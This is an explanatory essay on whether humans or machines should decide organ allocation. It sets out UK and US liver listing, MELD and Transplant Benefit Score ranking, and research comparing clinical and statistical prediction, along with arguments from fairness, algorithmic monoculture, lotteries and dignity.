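# Human or machine decisions in organ transplantation and other life-and-death allocation

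## How donor organs are allocated and what machines already decide

Organ transplantation replaces a failing organ with a working one, most often from someone who has just died. It is the only treatment for people whose livers have failed beyond recovery, and there are not enough donor livers for all of them. On 1 April 2023 the UK waiting list held 815 liver patients, and 1,148 more joined over the following twelve months. Mehew, Thomas and colleagues (2026) report in *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that 884 of them (45%) had a transplant within that year. In the United States, 9,516 people had a liver transplant in 2023, or 39% of the 10,538 on the list in January and the 13,954 who joined later that year. Some of the rest eventually get a liver, while others die first or become too ill to survive the operation.

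Allocation means deciding who gets each organ. In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules under a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). In the UK, a public body, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), writes them. Software already applies many of these rules, and more capable software could do more. If a machine could choose more accurately than a committee or a surgeon, would people still have good reason to want a human to choose?

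The answer may differ across the three decisions made before a patient receives a liver. Listing puts the patient on the waiting list. Ranking orders the listed patients for a particular donor organ. In offer acceptance, the patient's own transplant team accepts or declines the organ. The case of a 50-year-old liver donor who has died of a brain haemorrhage shows who does what. Doctors have confirmed the death by testing brain function, while a ventilator keeps the donor's blood moving.

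### Listing

Only someone already on the list can receive that liver, and in both countries people decide who gets on it. In the United States, a team at the transplant hospital assesses the patient's medical condition and psychosocial circumstances, according to OpenAnesthesia's *Graft Allocation and Recipient Selection for Liver Transplantation*. This team, called a selection committee, includes surgeons, physicians, social workers and others.

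British hospitals have similar teams but share national criteria. Under NHSBT's *Liver Transplantation* (2026), an adult with chronic liver disease normally needs a score of at least 49 on UKELD, a British index built from four blood tests. That score corresponds to a more than 9% risk of dying of liver disease within a year without a transplant. The patient must also have a more than 50% chance of being alive five years after the operation. NHSBT says this survival threshold may change with the supply of donors, so it reflects scarcity as well as medicine.

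Much of the rest depends on the team's judgement. The team decides whether someone with a history of heavy drinking is likely to return to it, and whether a history of drug use is "significant", a term NHSBT expressly leaves the team to interpret. Patients who fall outside the criteria can go to a National Appeals Panel, which is also made up of people.

### Ranking

Once the donor's details arrive, a computer ranks the patients on the waiting list. The US ranking depends mainly on MELD, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, which uses blood tests to estimate how soon a patient will die without a transplant. The formula the US first adopted, in 2002, uses three results: bilirubin, a pigment that a healthy liver clears; INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots; and creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear.

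MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and bilirubin and creatinine are in milligrams per decilitre. Any value below 1 counts as 1, creatinine above 4 counts as 4, and the final score is capped at 40. Suppose a patient has bilirubin of 4.0, an INR of 1.8 and creatinine of 1.5. Bilirubin contributes 3.78 × 1.386, or 5.24 points, the INR 11.20 × 0.588, or 6.58, and creatinine 9.57 × 0.405, or 3.88. Adding the constant, 6.43, gives 22.13, which rounds to 22. The weights are coefficients from a statistical model of survival, multiplied by ten, so in that model ten extra points mean a death rate about 2.7 times as high.

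The US added blood sodium to the score in 2016. The present version, MELD 3.0, took effect on 13 July 2023, by the date in OPTN's record of policy changes:

MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 × ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 × (137 − sodium) − 0.24 × (137 − sodium) × ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 × ln(INR) + 11.14 × ln(creatinine) + 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine) + 6

The new formula adds albumin, a protein the liver makes, gives women 1.33 extra points, and lowers the ceiling on creatinine from 4 to 3. The points for women correct a flaw in the older score. Creatinine comes from muscle, and women on average have less of it, so the same reading can mean worse kidney function in a woman than in a man. If the invented patient has a sodium of 132 and an albumin of 2.8, the score is now 26.7 for a woman, which rounds to 27, and 25.4 for a man, which rounds to 25. Under the original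 formula, both scored 22. The rise from 22 matters less than the woman's new place ahead of the man, because the new formula changed other patients' scores as well.

A patient's place in line depends on distance as well as score. Under OPTN's *Liver policy*, in force since February 2020, the 50-year-old's liver goes first to compatible patients in the two most urgent categories, Status 1A and 1B, at hospitals within 500 nautical miles. There are usually fewer than 50 such patients nationwide. Next come patients with a MELD of 37 or more, first within 150 nautical miles, then 250, then 500. The same three distances apply in turn to scores of 33 to 36, then 29 to 32, then 15 to 28. Even if the woman with a score of 27 were in the donor's own hospital, a patient with 29 at a hospital 490 nautical miles away would come before her.

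A hospital that thinks MELD understates a patient's urgency can ask the National Liver Review Board for an exception score, a procedure described in OPTN's *Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses*. The ranking uses the higher of the calculated and exception scores (OPTN, 2024). A person grants the exception, but a formula often sets the score. OPTN's *Updated Median MELD at Transplant Scores in Effect March 25* gives the example of the median MELD at transplant around the donor's hospital, minus three points.

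Britain ranks patients quite differently. NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) puts "super-urgent" patients first, then several small groups, including children with a rare liver cancer and patients who also need a bowel, heart or lung. If the donor is under 45 and meets some further conditions, children have a claim to part of the liver. For everyone else, the software first draws lots, with a 90% chance of assigning the liver to patients with chronic liver disease or the most common liver cancer and a 10% chance of assigning it to those with rarer conditions. It ranks the first group by the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS), which is predicted survival with this particular liver minus predicted survival without a transplant, and the second by waiting time. If two patients have the same TBS to five decimal places, the one with the lower registration number goes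 first.

This process depends on how the donor died. If doctors had declared death after the heart stopped, NHSBT would have offered the liver to a hospital, which would have chosen the patient.

### Offer acceptance

Once the liver has been matched to a patient, a person decides whether to accept it. In Britain the hospital has 45 minutes to answer, and NHSBT makes the recipient's surgeon responsible for the choice. The surgeon weighs the risks of this organ against the risk of waiting for another. If the surgeon declines, the liver is offered further down the list. American teams can also decline offers.

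In the British named-patient scheme, a surgeon can refuse a liver offered to the patient at the top of the list but cannot move a favoured patient up it. Even among super-urgent patients, a surgeon who wants an organ out of turn must first talk to the surgeons whose patients rank higher.

Surgeons often use the veto. NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports a median of two named offers per patient between March 2018 and September 2025. Sixty-nine patients had eleven or more, and one had 34. Hospitals turned down 2,006 livers at every stage of the ordinary sequence. NHSBT then offered these to all hospitals at once, for any suitable patient, and 777 were transplanted. Hospitals also chose the recipients in the 1,699 transplants from donors whose hearts had stopped. In total, a hospital rather than the score chose the recipient in roughly 2,500 of 6,623 transplants,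 more than a third.

It is hard to know how good surgeons' refusals are. Mehew and colleagues point out that surgeons decline a liver because they expect it to do badly, but unless someone transplants it, nobody learns whether they were right. The same missing information will complicate any comparison between surgeons and machines at this stage.

### Kinds of machine, and how much authority they hold

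"Machine" covers several kinds of system here. An allocation formula is a published rule that turns patient and donor data into a priority score. A learned predictor is a statistical or machine-learning model fitted to past cases to forecast an outcome such as survival. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on text. It can read a case description and answer with a choice and reasons.

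The distinction between the first two is blurry. MELD's weights came from fitting a model to patients' records, and NHSBT re-estimated the TBS's weights in October 2022. Both formulas are learned predictors that have been fixed, published and adopted for official use. Newer machine-learning models differ mostly in being harder to inspect, since anyone can check the score of 22 above with a calculator but not the output of a network with thousands of weights. An LLM is further from a formula because it can return a verdict without an explicit score. The two countries' liver rules rank patients by published scores, without using LLMs.

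How much authority a machine has is separate from how intelligent it is. A machine can advise, as when a surgeon considers a survival estimate before deciding. It can decide subject to override, which means a human can set aside its output in a particular case; MELD with its review board comes close to this. Or it can decide alone, as already happens in the British draw between two groups of patients and in the tie-break by registration number, neither of which requires any intelligence.

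### Predicting and weighing

Every allocation involves two tasks: predicting what will happen to each patient with and without the organ, and weighing urgency, benefit, fairness and responsibility against one another.

Suppose a liver suits two patients, Ruth and Omar. Ruth would live about a month without it and three and a half years with it. Omar would live six months without it and five years with it. Ruth should have it if urgency counts most, but Omar should if benefit does, since he gains four and a half years and she gains a little under three and a half. Omar might also have waited twice as long, or Ruth's liver might have failed because of drink. Even perfect survival forecasts would not settle how much each of these considerations should count. The American ranking tends to favour Ruth and the British score tends to favour Omar, and no further data could show that either country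 is mistaken.

Goldberg, a liver specialist at the University of Miami, lists utility, equity and priority for the sickest as the core principles. Ruth and Omar show how easily these conflict, and a machine's accuracy does not settle how to weigh them. In *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023) use "accuracy" to mean both predicting survival more accurately and applying agreed weights more faithfully. If the guideline gives urgency 70% of the weight and survival 30%, a committee may start to favour survival without noticing, while software will keep to the set weights. But there is no record of correct answers against which to test whether 70 to 30 is the right split.

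For American kidneys, those weights came from years of public argument, which Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) recounts. A redesign began in 2003 to maximise the years of life that recipients gain. A 2008 proposal would have favoured younger patients across the board. A later one matched donors and recipients by age, and the government objected that this broke the law against age discrimination. A different system started in late 2014. For livers, OPTN planned to replace the bands and circles with a single points total. OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines* says the total would combine medical urgency, the candidate's biology, patient access and efficient placement. HRSA then ordered a pause, as committee members heard in July 2025 (OPTN (2025)).

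Predicting outcomes and judging what matters overlap. Choosing to predict survival over five years, rather than one or twenty, is a judgement about what matters. In May 2023, after discussion in two committees, the British scheme set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero in part of the TBS, although it had been statistically significant (NHSBT). Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues also consider training a machine on past human decisions. Such a machine would learn the committees' weights, and any biases behind them, without anyone writing the weights down. They note that some people therefore want it used only as an aid, so that a committee can compare its own reasoning with the machine's output.

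### What it means to prefer a human

"People prefer a human" can mean at least three things. It may mean that patients want a human to decide their own case. The woman with a MELD of 27 might want a doctor who can look at her and plead for her, particularly if the formula ranks her low. It may instead mean that citizens would choose human decisions as a policy. The same woman could vote for the formula, knowing that every other patient also has a doctor who can plead. Or it may be a moral claim that patients are owed a human decision whether or not they ask for one. A survey can measure what patients want and how citizens would vote, but it can't settle the moral claim, which needs an argument to support it.

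Each of these also comes in two versions. Someone may prefer human decisions because they think humans decide better, for example because a committee notices what blood tests miss. They should give up that preference if the evidence goes against it. Someone else may prefer human decisions even if they are no better than a machine's, or worse.

The second version is hard to state precisely. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues report that studies have repeatedly found that laypeople prefer humans to make medical or ethical decisions when all else is equal. In that case, choosing the human leads to no extra deaths. But suppose that over a thousand livers, the machine's choices would result in 20 fewer deaths than the committee's. Someone who still prefers the committee has to say whether 20 extra deaths are acceptable, and then whether 200 would be. The acceptable number may also differ by stage,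 since a listing team has examined its patient, while ranking compares people who may be hundreds of miles apart, and no single doctor has met them all.

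## The case for the more accurate decision-maker

If a machine would allocate organs better than people do, the argument for letting it decide is short:

1. Organs should go where they save as much life as fairness allows.
2. One of the available decision-makers achieves this better than the rest.
3. Whether a decision-maker is human makes no difference in itself.
4. So the better decision-maker should decide, human or not.

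The third premise usually goes unstated, but the conclusion depends on it. Someone who believes that dignity entitles a patient to a human judge can agree that the machine saves more lives and still reject the conclusion. The same argument would support using committees if they turned out to be more accurate. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues would likewise drop their own case for AI if AI proved less accurate or less consistent than people.

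### Ten deaths in a thousand

Suppose 1,500 patients need a liver this year, there are 1,000 livers, and anyone who doesn't get one dies within the year. If a committee picks the recipients, 900 of them are alive a year later, compared with 910 if a machine picks.

The ten extra lives the machine saves are a net difference, not ten particular people whom the committee condemns. Suppose the committee and the machine agree on 900 recipients, of whom 820 survive, and disagree about who should get the last 100 livers. With a liver, 80 of the 100 patients the committee prefers would survive, compared with 90 of the 100 the machine prefers. Switching from the committee to the machine would therefore save 90 people who would otherwise have died, but 80 people whom the committee would have saved would die.

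Each of the eighty has as much to lose as each of the ninety, so the case for the machine rests on the numbers. The philosopher John Taurek denied that numbers should count. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, illustrates the disagreement with a coastguard who can reach only one of two lifeboats, one holding one sailor and the other five, before a storm sinks both. Taurek would toss a coin, which gives all six an even chance. The bioethicist John Harris's view leads to the same conclusion, because he thinks each sailor's wish to go on living makes their lives equally valuable. But this doesn't support the committee, because if numbers don't count, the livers in dispute should be allocated by lottery.

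Few people agree with Taurek. Savulescu reports that in *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey on rationing in neonatal intensive care, only 2 of 109 people chose to flip a coin. The other 107 chose to send the boat to save the five.

Savulescu's own reply uses an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. A sailor who doesn't know which boat they will be in has a five-in-six chance of living if the coastguard goes to the larger group, and one in two if the coastguard tosses a coin. A liver patient who knows only that they are one of the 1,500 has a 60% chance of surviving the year under the committee (900 in 1,500) and a 60.7% chance under the machine, a gain of one chance in 150. A self-interested patient has no reason to turn down this small gain unless they value a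 human decision for its own sake, in which case they would be giving up that extra chance of survival to have a human decide.

Imagining the veil changes people's answers. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, found that people who had first reasoned this way made choices with a greater total benefit, in cases including a medical dilemma and a real donation to charity. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, asked 414 people, and then another 1,276, which ventilator policy they would want if they didn't know whether they were younger or older. Support for saving younger patients rose, and older participants, who had opposed it, came to support it.

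Self-interest had evidently biased the older participants' answers. That doesn't make the new answers correct. Both groups of researchers compared outcomes and policies, so they did not test whether people behind the veil would accept a machine as the decision-maker. The veil also doesn't settle how much weight the worst outcome should have. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat* notes that many readers of Rawls think the veil favours whoever is worst off. With livers, that could mean giving priority to the sickest patient even when another would gain more years.

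### Advantages besides accuracy

Two patients with the same case should get the same decision, but they may not when people decide. Segal's *Can algorithms make the rationing of care more equitable and just?* gives the example of an emergency department where two patients need the same scanner. Whether a neurologist or an emergency physician sees them should make no difference, but in practice it can. Inconsistency is unfair to the patient who is seen by the stricter doctor. It also reduces accuracy, since a committee that weighs urgency heavily on Monday and lightly on Thursday must be wrong on at least one of those days. Software removes this variation, but only between patients who look alike in the data. Two people with identical blood results may differ in ways that a doctor at the bedside would see at once.

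Impartiality is harder for doctors than for most officials, because a doctor's first duty is to their own patient. Segal points out that two doctors competing for one scarce resource can each exaggerate how ill their patient is, and the patient whose doctor exaggerates less loses out. Other loyalties may also affect decisions. *Explicit discrimination and ingroup favoritism, but no implicit biases* describes an experiment in which people made 19 hypothetical choices between two patients who needed the last ventilator. The patients differed in only one feature, which had no bearing on survival. Participants could draw lots instead of choosing, but they still discriminated openly and favoured their own group. Because the choices were hypothetical, they are weak evidence about how a transplant committee behaves.

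A formula avoids the bias of doctors who favour their own patients, but it can inherit unfairness from its data. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) observe in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that survival forecasts depend partly on the treatment and insurance people had in the past. A model could therefore favour a patient who had always been able to afford good care, even if it gave no weight to who the patient's doctor was.

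Speed matters more at some stages than at others. A British surgeon has 45 minutes to answer an organ offer, and a forecast that takes seconds leaves more of that time to think. The decision to put an ordinary patient on the waiting list rarely has to be made within the hour.

Finally, a machine could relieve clinicians of a decision that many find painful, though it is not obvious that deciding who dies should be easy. Segal argues that doctors feel responsible for the patient in front of them and find it hard to say that someone else will get the treatment. As a result, most patients never learn that anyone rationed their care. Published rules make the rationing visible and give patients something to appeal against. But a committee could also follow published rules, so openness is a stronger argument for rules than for machines.

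### Clinical judgement against statistical rules

Researchers were testing whether formulas could predict better than professionals long before anyone proposed AI for transplants. The earliest comparison known to Grove and Meehl dates from 1928 (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996). The sociologist Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 parolees in Illinois, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists who also made forecasts were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a good many cases undecided.

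In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counsellors predicted students' first-year grades. They had interviewed each student and also had personality tests, an eight-page questionnaire and other information. An equation predicted the same grades from two numbers, an aptitude score and the student's high school record. The counsellors were about as accurate as the equation for women and less accurate for men.

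Paul Meehl's 1954 book reviewed about 20 studies comparing clinicians with statistical methods. Meehl scored one as a win for the clinicians, but its statistics were inflated and it should have counted as a tie. In all the others, the statistical method did at least as well. Grove later pooled 136 studies and published the full analysis with four colleagues in 2000. A method counted as the winner only if it led by at least 0.1 on a common scale of effect size, roughly the gap between being right 50% of the time and 60%. The formulas won 64 studies, the clinicians won 8, and the other 64 were close to level.

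Clinicians with more experience or training did no better, and in most of the studies clinicians had all the information the formula used and more. Grove had hoped to find fields in which clinicians reliably do better than the formula, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to the clinicians' extra information.

So nearly half the studies found no worthwhile gain in accuracy. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because formulas are cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least twelve times as much as a clerk applying a formula. Such savings matter little in transplantation, where the cost of a meeting is trivial compared with a life. If a committee and a machine were equally accurate, accuracy would give no reason to prefer either. There does seem to be a difference in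 one narrow task, predicting how urgently a patient needs a liver, where Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues report that MELD is more accurate than clinicians.

The best-known objection to formulas, that they can miss a decisive fact, comes from Meehl's own book. Suppose an equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast. That person should overrule the equation. Similarly, a surgeon might learn that the patient at the top of the transplant list developed a serious infection this morning.

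But clinicians too often think they have found a broken leg, an exceptional fact that justifies overriding the formula. Suppose a clinician and a formula make 100 yes-or-no predictions and agree on 80. Any difference in their scores must come from the other 20. If the clinician is right on 12 of those and the formula on 8, the clinician scores four points higher. Clinicians hardly ever outscore the formula. When the scores are level, clinicians must be right in about half the cases where they disagree with the formula, and in fewer than that when the formula scores higher.

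Grove and Meehl add that many of those departures from the equation occur because clinicians weigh the same facts inconsistently, not because they deliberately make exceptions. Some departures could still be good exceptions, but in 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated deliberate exceptions from inconsistent weighing. They would let clinicians overrule the equation only when a fact is as obvious as a plaster cast and its consequence is as certain.

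Another objection is that a patient is an individual and not a statistic. Grove and Meehl answer with a prisoner whom a dictator forces to play Russian roulette with a choice of two revolvers, one with five of its six chambers loaded and the other with only one. The prisoner will play only once, but would be foolish to think that the odds don't matter. They admit, however, that a patient belongs to many groups at once, and that the forecast depends on which group the statistician uses. Meehl's own risk of dying within the year, based on the figure for a white man of 75, rose when his damaged heart valve was taken into account and fell when his daily five-mile walk was added.

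A hospital that uses both a committee and a formula must still choose which to follow when they rank different patients first, because there is only one liver.

### More accurate at what?

Accuracy can be judged only after someone has chosen a target, the outcome that the model is built to predict. The choice of target matters in the example of the 1,000 livers once we drop the assumption that everyone without a transplant dies. The machine selected recipients who would be alive after a year, so it may well have favoured healthier patients, some of whom could have waited. Suppose 30 of the machine's 100 preferred patients would survive the year without a transplant, but only 5 of the committee's 100 would.

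| Alive after a year | If the committee chooses | If the machine chooses |
|---|---|---|
| The committee's 100 preferred patients | 80 | 5 |
| The machine's 100 preferred patients | 30 | 90 |
| Both groups together | 110 | 95 |

The machine still has 910 surviving recipients, compared with 900 for the committee, but 15 more people die under the machine. Its designers set it the wrong task, although it does that task better than the committee does.

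The designers could fix this by predicting benefit instead, as the British score is meant to do, although simulations suggest it predicts benefit poorly for some patients with liver cancer. They would then have to decide whether to count lives, years of life or years adjusted for quality. Savulescu describes a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old who would each gain 20 years from treatment. A better forecast would not help choose between them, because their expected gains are already equal. Someone who cares only about total benefit would be indifferent, but the public, in the surveys Savulescu cites, strongly prefers to save the younger one.

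This weakens the second premise more than the psychological studies support it. Those studies compared how well humans and machines predicted the same thing. In allocation, a machine may predict survival better than a committee that is pursuing a different, and perhaps better, goal.

Defenders of machines can fairly reply that people also act on targets, often without stating them. During the pandemic, British doctors feared that an age limit for ventilators would break discrimination law, so they used "frailty" instead. Savulescu argues that frailty was a stand-in for the chance, length and quality of survival. Treating patients in order of arrival also determines who lives, even though it feels to doctors like making no decision, and it can give a ventilator to someone very unlikely to benefit.

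People can at least argue with a written target. Savulescu proposes "algorithmic bioethics", in which a policy's values appear openly as steps in a decision tree, so that anyone who disagrees with one can propose a change. This defence works well for a published formula, but less well for a model trained on past committee decisions, which is trained only to match those decisions, whatever the committees were aiming at. A vague human aim also has an advantage, because a committee can reconsider immediately when its guideline gives an absurd result in a particular case, whereas a formula keeps producing that result until somebody notices and rewrites it.

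### The same mistake everywhere

A patient turned down by one American transplant hospital can apply to another, where the committee may decide differently. If every hospital used the same model, applying again would be pointless. Jain and colleagues object to fixed rules because a person whom a rule underrates loses every time it is applied.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry is exaggerated. Their main subject is hiring, where the number of jobs is roughly fixed. Suppose three candidates apply to two employers with one job each. If the employers share a single ranking, there are six possible orders, and each candidate misses out in two. If each employer has its own ranking, there are 36 combinations, and each candidate misses out in 12, so the risk is one in three either way. Likewise, a patient who gets a liver because a second committee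 was more generous takes one that somebody else would have had.

Human errors also vary less from person to person than the objection implies. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents, so a second interviewer may only repeat the first one's mistake. If most transplant committees distrust the same kind of patient, a second committee offers that patient little protection.

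Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to later work, and their reply fails at one stage of transplantation. It assumes a fixed number of places, but the number of transplants depends on whether hospitals accept the livers they are offered. In Britain, more than a third of the livers declined throughout the ordinary sequence of offers went to a patient after being offered to all hospitals. Some of those late acceptances must have come from hospitals that had a more suitable patient, rather than a different opinion of the liver. Still, if a single model decided for every hospital and underrated livers from older donors, no surgeon would be able to accept the ones it wrongly declined, and the total number of transplants could fall.

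The mistake might also never come to light. Hedden and Raghavan illustrate this with two slot machines whose payouts are unknown. Each player picks the machine that has paid better so far. If the better machine starts with a run of losses, players who share one record will abandon it and never learn that it was better. Players in groups with separate records are less likely to all give up on it. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to using one algorithm everywhere. The objection applies closely to organ offers, because nobody learns how a declined liver would have done. A surgeon who keeps using a kind of liver that others reject may be wrong, but those transplants produce evidence that could show whether that is so.

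One remedy is to combine many judgements into one. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations of hiring from 1,000 candidates, a single ranking that averaged all the employers' estimates did better than separate rankings, because every decision drew on all the information. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues similarly suggest that a model trained on several committees' judgements could reduce the biases of any one committee. But once the committees stop meeting, it is difficult to keep supplying the model with independent opinions.

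Jain and colleagues prefer a lottery. If one kidney patient has a 51% chance of surviving and another has 49%, they think it unfair for the second to have no chance of getting the kidney, since that patient has a claim on it too. Many people seem to agree. Savulescu reports that significantly more survey participants chose a coin toss when the odds were this close. A lottery between patients with 99% and 1% chances would be perverse, so Jain and colleagues also describe a version that gives the first organs to the patients with the strongest claims and draws lots only among patients near the cut-off.

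In one of their simulations, this partial lottery lowered the success rate by two percentage points. When there were more than two decision-makers, it also cut by over 20% the share of people whom all of them rejected. With 1,000 livers, a two-point drop would mean 20 fewer survivors, twice the number the machine gained over the committee. Jain and colleagues answer that forecasts near the cut-off are so uncertain that the apparent loss may not be real. That is plausible when the forecasts are 51% and 49%, but much less so for two groups of a hundred in which 90 and 80 would survive.

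They add that ordinary human inconsistency cannot replace the lottery, because it doesn't distribute chances according to the strength of people's claims. Social bias tends to concentrate bad outcomes on the same marginalised groups. Anyone who wants variety for the sake of fairness would therefore do better to add a random draw to the machine, as Britain already does between groups of liver patients, than to keep a committee for its unpredictability.

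## Whether a human refusal respects the patient more

The case for the more accurate decision-maker depended on the assumption that whether a human decides doesn't matter in itself. People who reject that assumption often appeal to dignity, the equal worth every human being has regardless of talent, conduct or usefulness. In their view, a patient who dies because the liver went to someone else is unlucky, and also suffers an indignity if a machine rather than a committee made that decision.

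Improving the machines would not answer this objection. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) discusses the Red Cross's distinction between objections that depend on the limits of technology and ethical objections that hold whatever the technology can do. If a model underrates women, its designers can correct it. But the philosopher Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that the threat to dignity would remain even if human experts agreed that the AI had decided correctly. Whether that is true depends on what the indignity is, and defenders of human decisions give several accounts of it.

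### Grasping what the loss means

Susienka starts from "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are due simply as moral agents. Susienka argues that patients facing a life-and-death decision get this respect only if someone bears the decision's moral weight, which means endorsing it for this patient while understanding what it will do to their life. A machine has no emotions or self-consciousness and isn't vulnerable as people are, so it cannot understand what a father loses by dying at 45. Nobody bears the moral weight of the machine's decision, even if the decision is correct.

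But a person can feel the weight of a refusal without having made the decision. The doctor who tells the father that there will be no liver knows what that means, whether a person or a formula ranked the patients. Susienka replies that reporting a decision falls short of endorsing it, and that doctors who defer because "the AI knows best" are suppressing their own judgement. That seems right about a doctor who only reads out the result, but it is less convincing about one who has studied the formula, thinks it fair and would defend its result to the father. If that doctor had also made the decision, the father would have gained only the chance that the doctor would choose differently.

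If respect requires feeling the weight of the decision, a committee that turns down its fourth patient of the afternoon without much thought fails that patient too. Susienka accepts something close to this, writing that such a decision "ought not leave us cold". The argument therefore supports only committees whose members care, and serving on a committee doesn't ensure that they do.

### Handing over the duty

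Susienka's other main argument is about the people who decide. A doctor owes a patient care because of their relationship, and handing a life-and-death decision to a machine demeans the doctor's role. Susienka also sees a loss for citizens, following the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracy breaks down when people stop feeling "effective responsibility" for their society. Committee members who have to apply a rule about drinking to a particular patient may begin to doubt the rule, and fewer people will have occasion to do so if a machine applies it instead.

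In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Tasioulas (2023) finds a similar idea in the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. Weizenbaum built Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, and was alarmed when articles in medical journals proposed using improved versions to treat hundreds of patients at once. He concluded that people should not hand certain human functions to computers, however capable computers become.

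People can also exercise responsibility by choosing a machine. Brownsword argues in *From Erewhon to AlphaGo* that humans express their dignity when they freely choose to do the right thing. Americans debated kidney allocation for years before adopting a new formula, and those who supported it because they thought it fair were making that kind of choice. They arguably took more responsibility than citizens who leave the matter to hospital committees whose meetings they never see.

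The doctor's duty of care also covers only part of the process. A listing team has taken on a particular patient and owes that patient its attention. No doctor has that duty to everyone on a national list, and a surgeon's loyalty to one patient on it is a good reason for someone else to rank the patients.

Another worry is that a society that hands one hard decision after another to machines may get worse at making any of them. Tasioulas suggests that people may have a right to live in a society that reserves enough important decisions for humans, though each society could largely choose which ones. On that view, a country could let a machine rank liver patients as long as it kept enough other decisions, such as criminal sentencing, for people.

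### A person or a statistic

Susienka writes that "I deserve a judgment about my case" rather than a report about people who are similar in a few respects. Tasioulas asks in *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) whether respecting people's autonomy requires judging them by their own words and deeds rather than by how others with the same characteristics behaved.

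German constitutional law has a related principle, the "object formula", which forbids the state to treat a human being as a mere object of its action. *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity* (Orwat, 2024) uses that body of law to assess algorithms. A "prediction" about someone, as AI researchers use the word, usually assigns the person to a category, often built from the data of groups that don't include that person, without anyone examining the individual's own situation.

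But committees also reason from other people's cases. A surgeon who says that patients with this much heart disease rarely survive the operation is relying on earlier patients, and without them could not judge what the operation was likely to achieve. Susienka goes too far in claiming that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability, since Grove and Meehl's prisoner, choosing between two revolvers, had good reason to care about the odds.

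A narrower complaint still holds against forecasts of what patients will do, and the demand for individual judgement is strongest there. These forecasts mostly matter for listing. MELD uses a patient's own blood tests, and although its weights come from other patients, it doesn't predict anyone's choices. A forecast that a man will start drinking again because other men of his age and district did so treats his future conduct as something that happens to him, like a rising bilirubin, even though he may have stopped for good.

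A committee can make the same mistake by guessing from a man's job or marriage, but it can also interview him. Orwat cites the legal scholar Höfling's suggestion that a procedure which objectifies people may still be compatible with dignity if other mechanisms protect their status as subjects. A hospital's right to ask a review board for an exception score might be one such mechanism, since it lets the hospital argue that the formula has missed something about the patient.

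### Reasons

In Plato's *Laws*, slave doctors, who mostly treat slaves, prescribe by trial and error, explain nothing and rush off to the next patient. Free doctors talk to patients and their friends, explain the illness, and prescribe nothing until the patient agrees. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) compares machine learning to the slave doctor's method.

Tasioulas is discussing whether AI should replace appeal judges. A judge who gives reasons helps the losing side understand the decision, challenge it, and see that someone considered their arguments. The reasons also give some assurance that the judge reached the right result because of the law and not by luck. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh thinks only the result matters. If an AI's written opinions persuade a panel of experts at least as well as those of human judges, he doesn't mind how the AI arrived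 at them.

Tasioulas replies with the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the picture. A transplant model could likewise be right for the wrong reason, for instance by picking up which hospital had ordered the tests. Its workings might be a trade secret, or too technical for patients to follow. Even a clear and sensible justification would be "fool's gold" if it had played no part in producing the decision.

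This is a serious problem for some machines, because an LLM can write a fluent explanation of why one patient should come before another even if that explanation did not determine its answer. It is hardly a problem for MELD, because the formula is public and the score does determine the patient's place. Tasioulas grants that older, rule-based AI might meet the demand for explanations. The duty to give reasons is therefore an objection to opaque models rather than to machines in general.

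It also counts against human committees that don't explain themselves, as Plato's slave doctors didn't, or that decide on instinct and find reasons afterwards. Tasioulas anticipates the complaint that he compares real machines with ideal judges. He answers that people can at least hope for honest reasons from a human, whereas it makes no sense to hope for them from a machine. That answer works better for an institution that has time to improve than for a patient who will die before it improves.

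### Someone to answer for the decision

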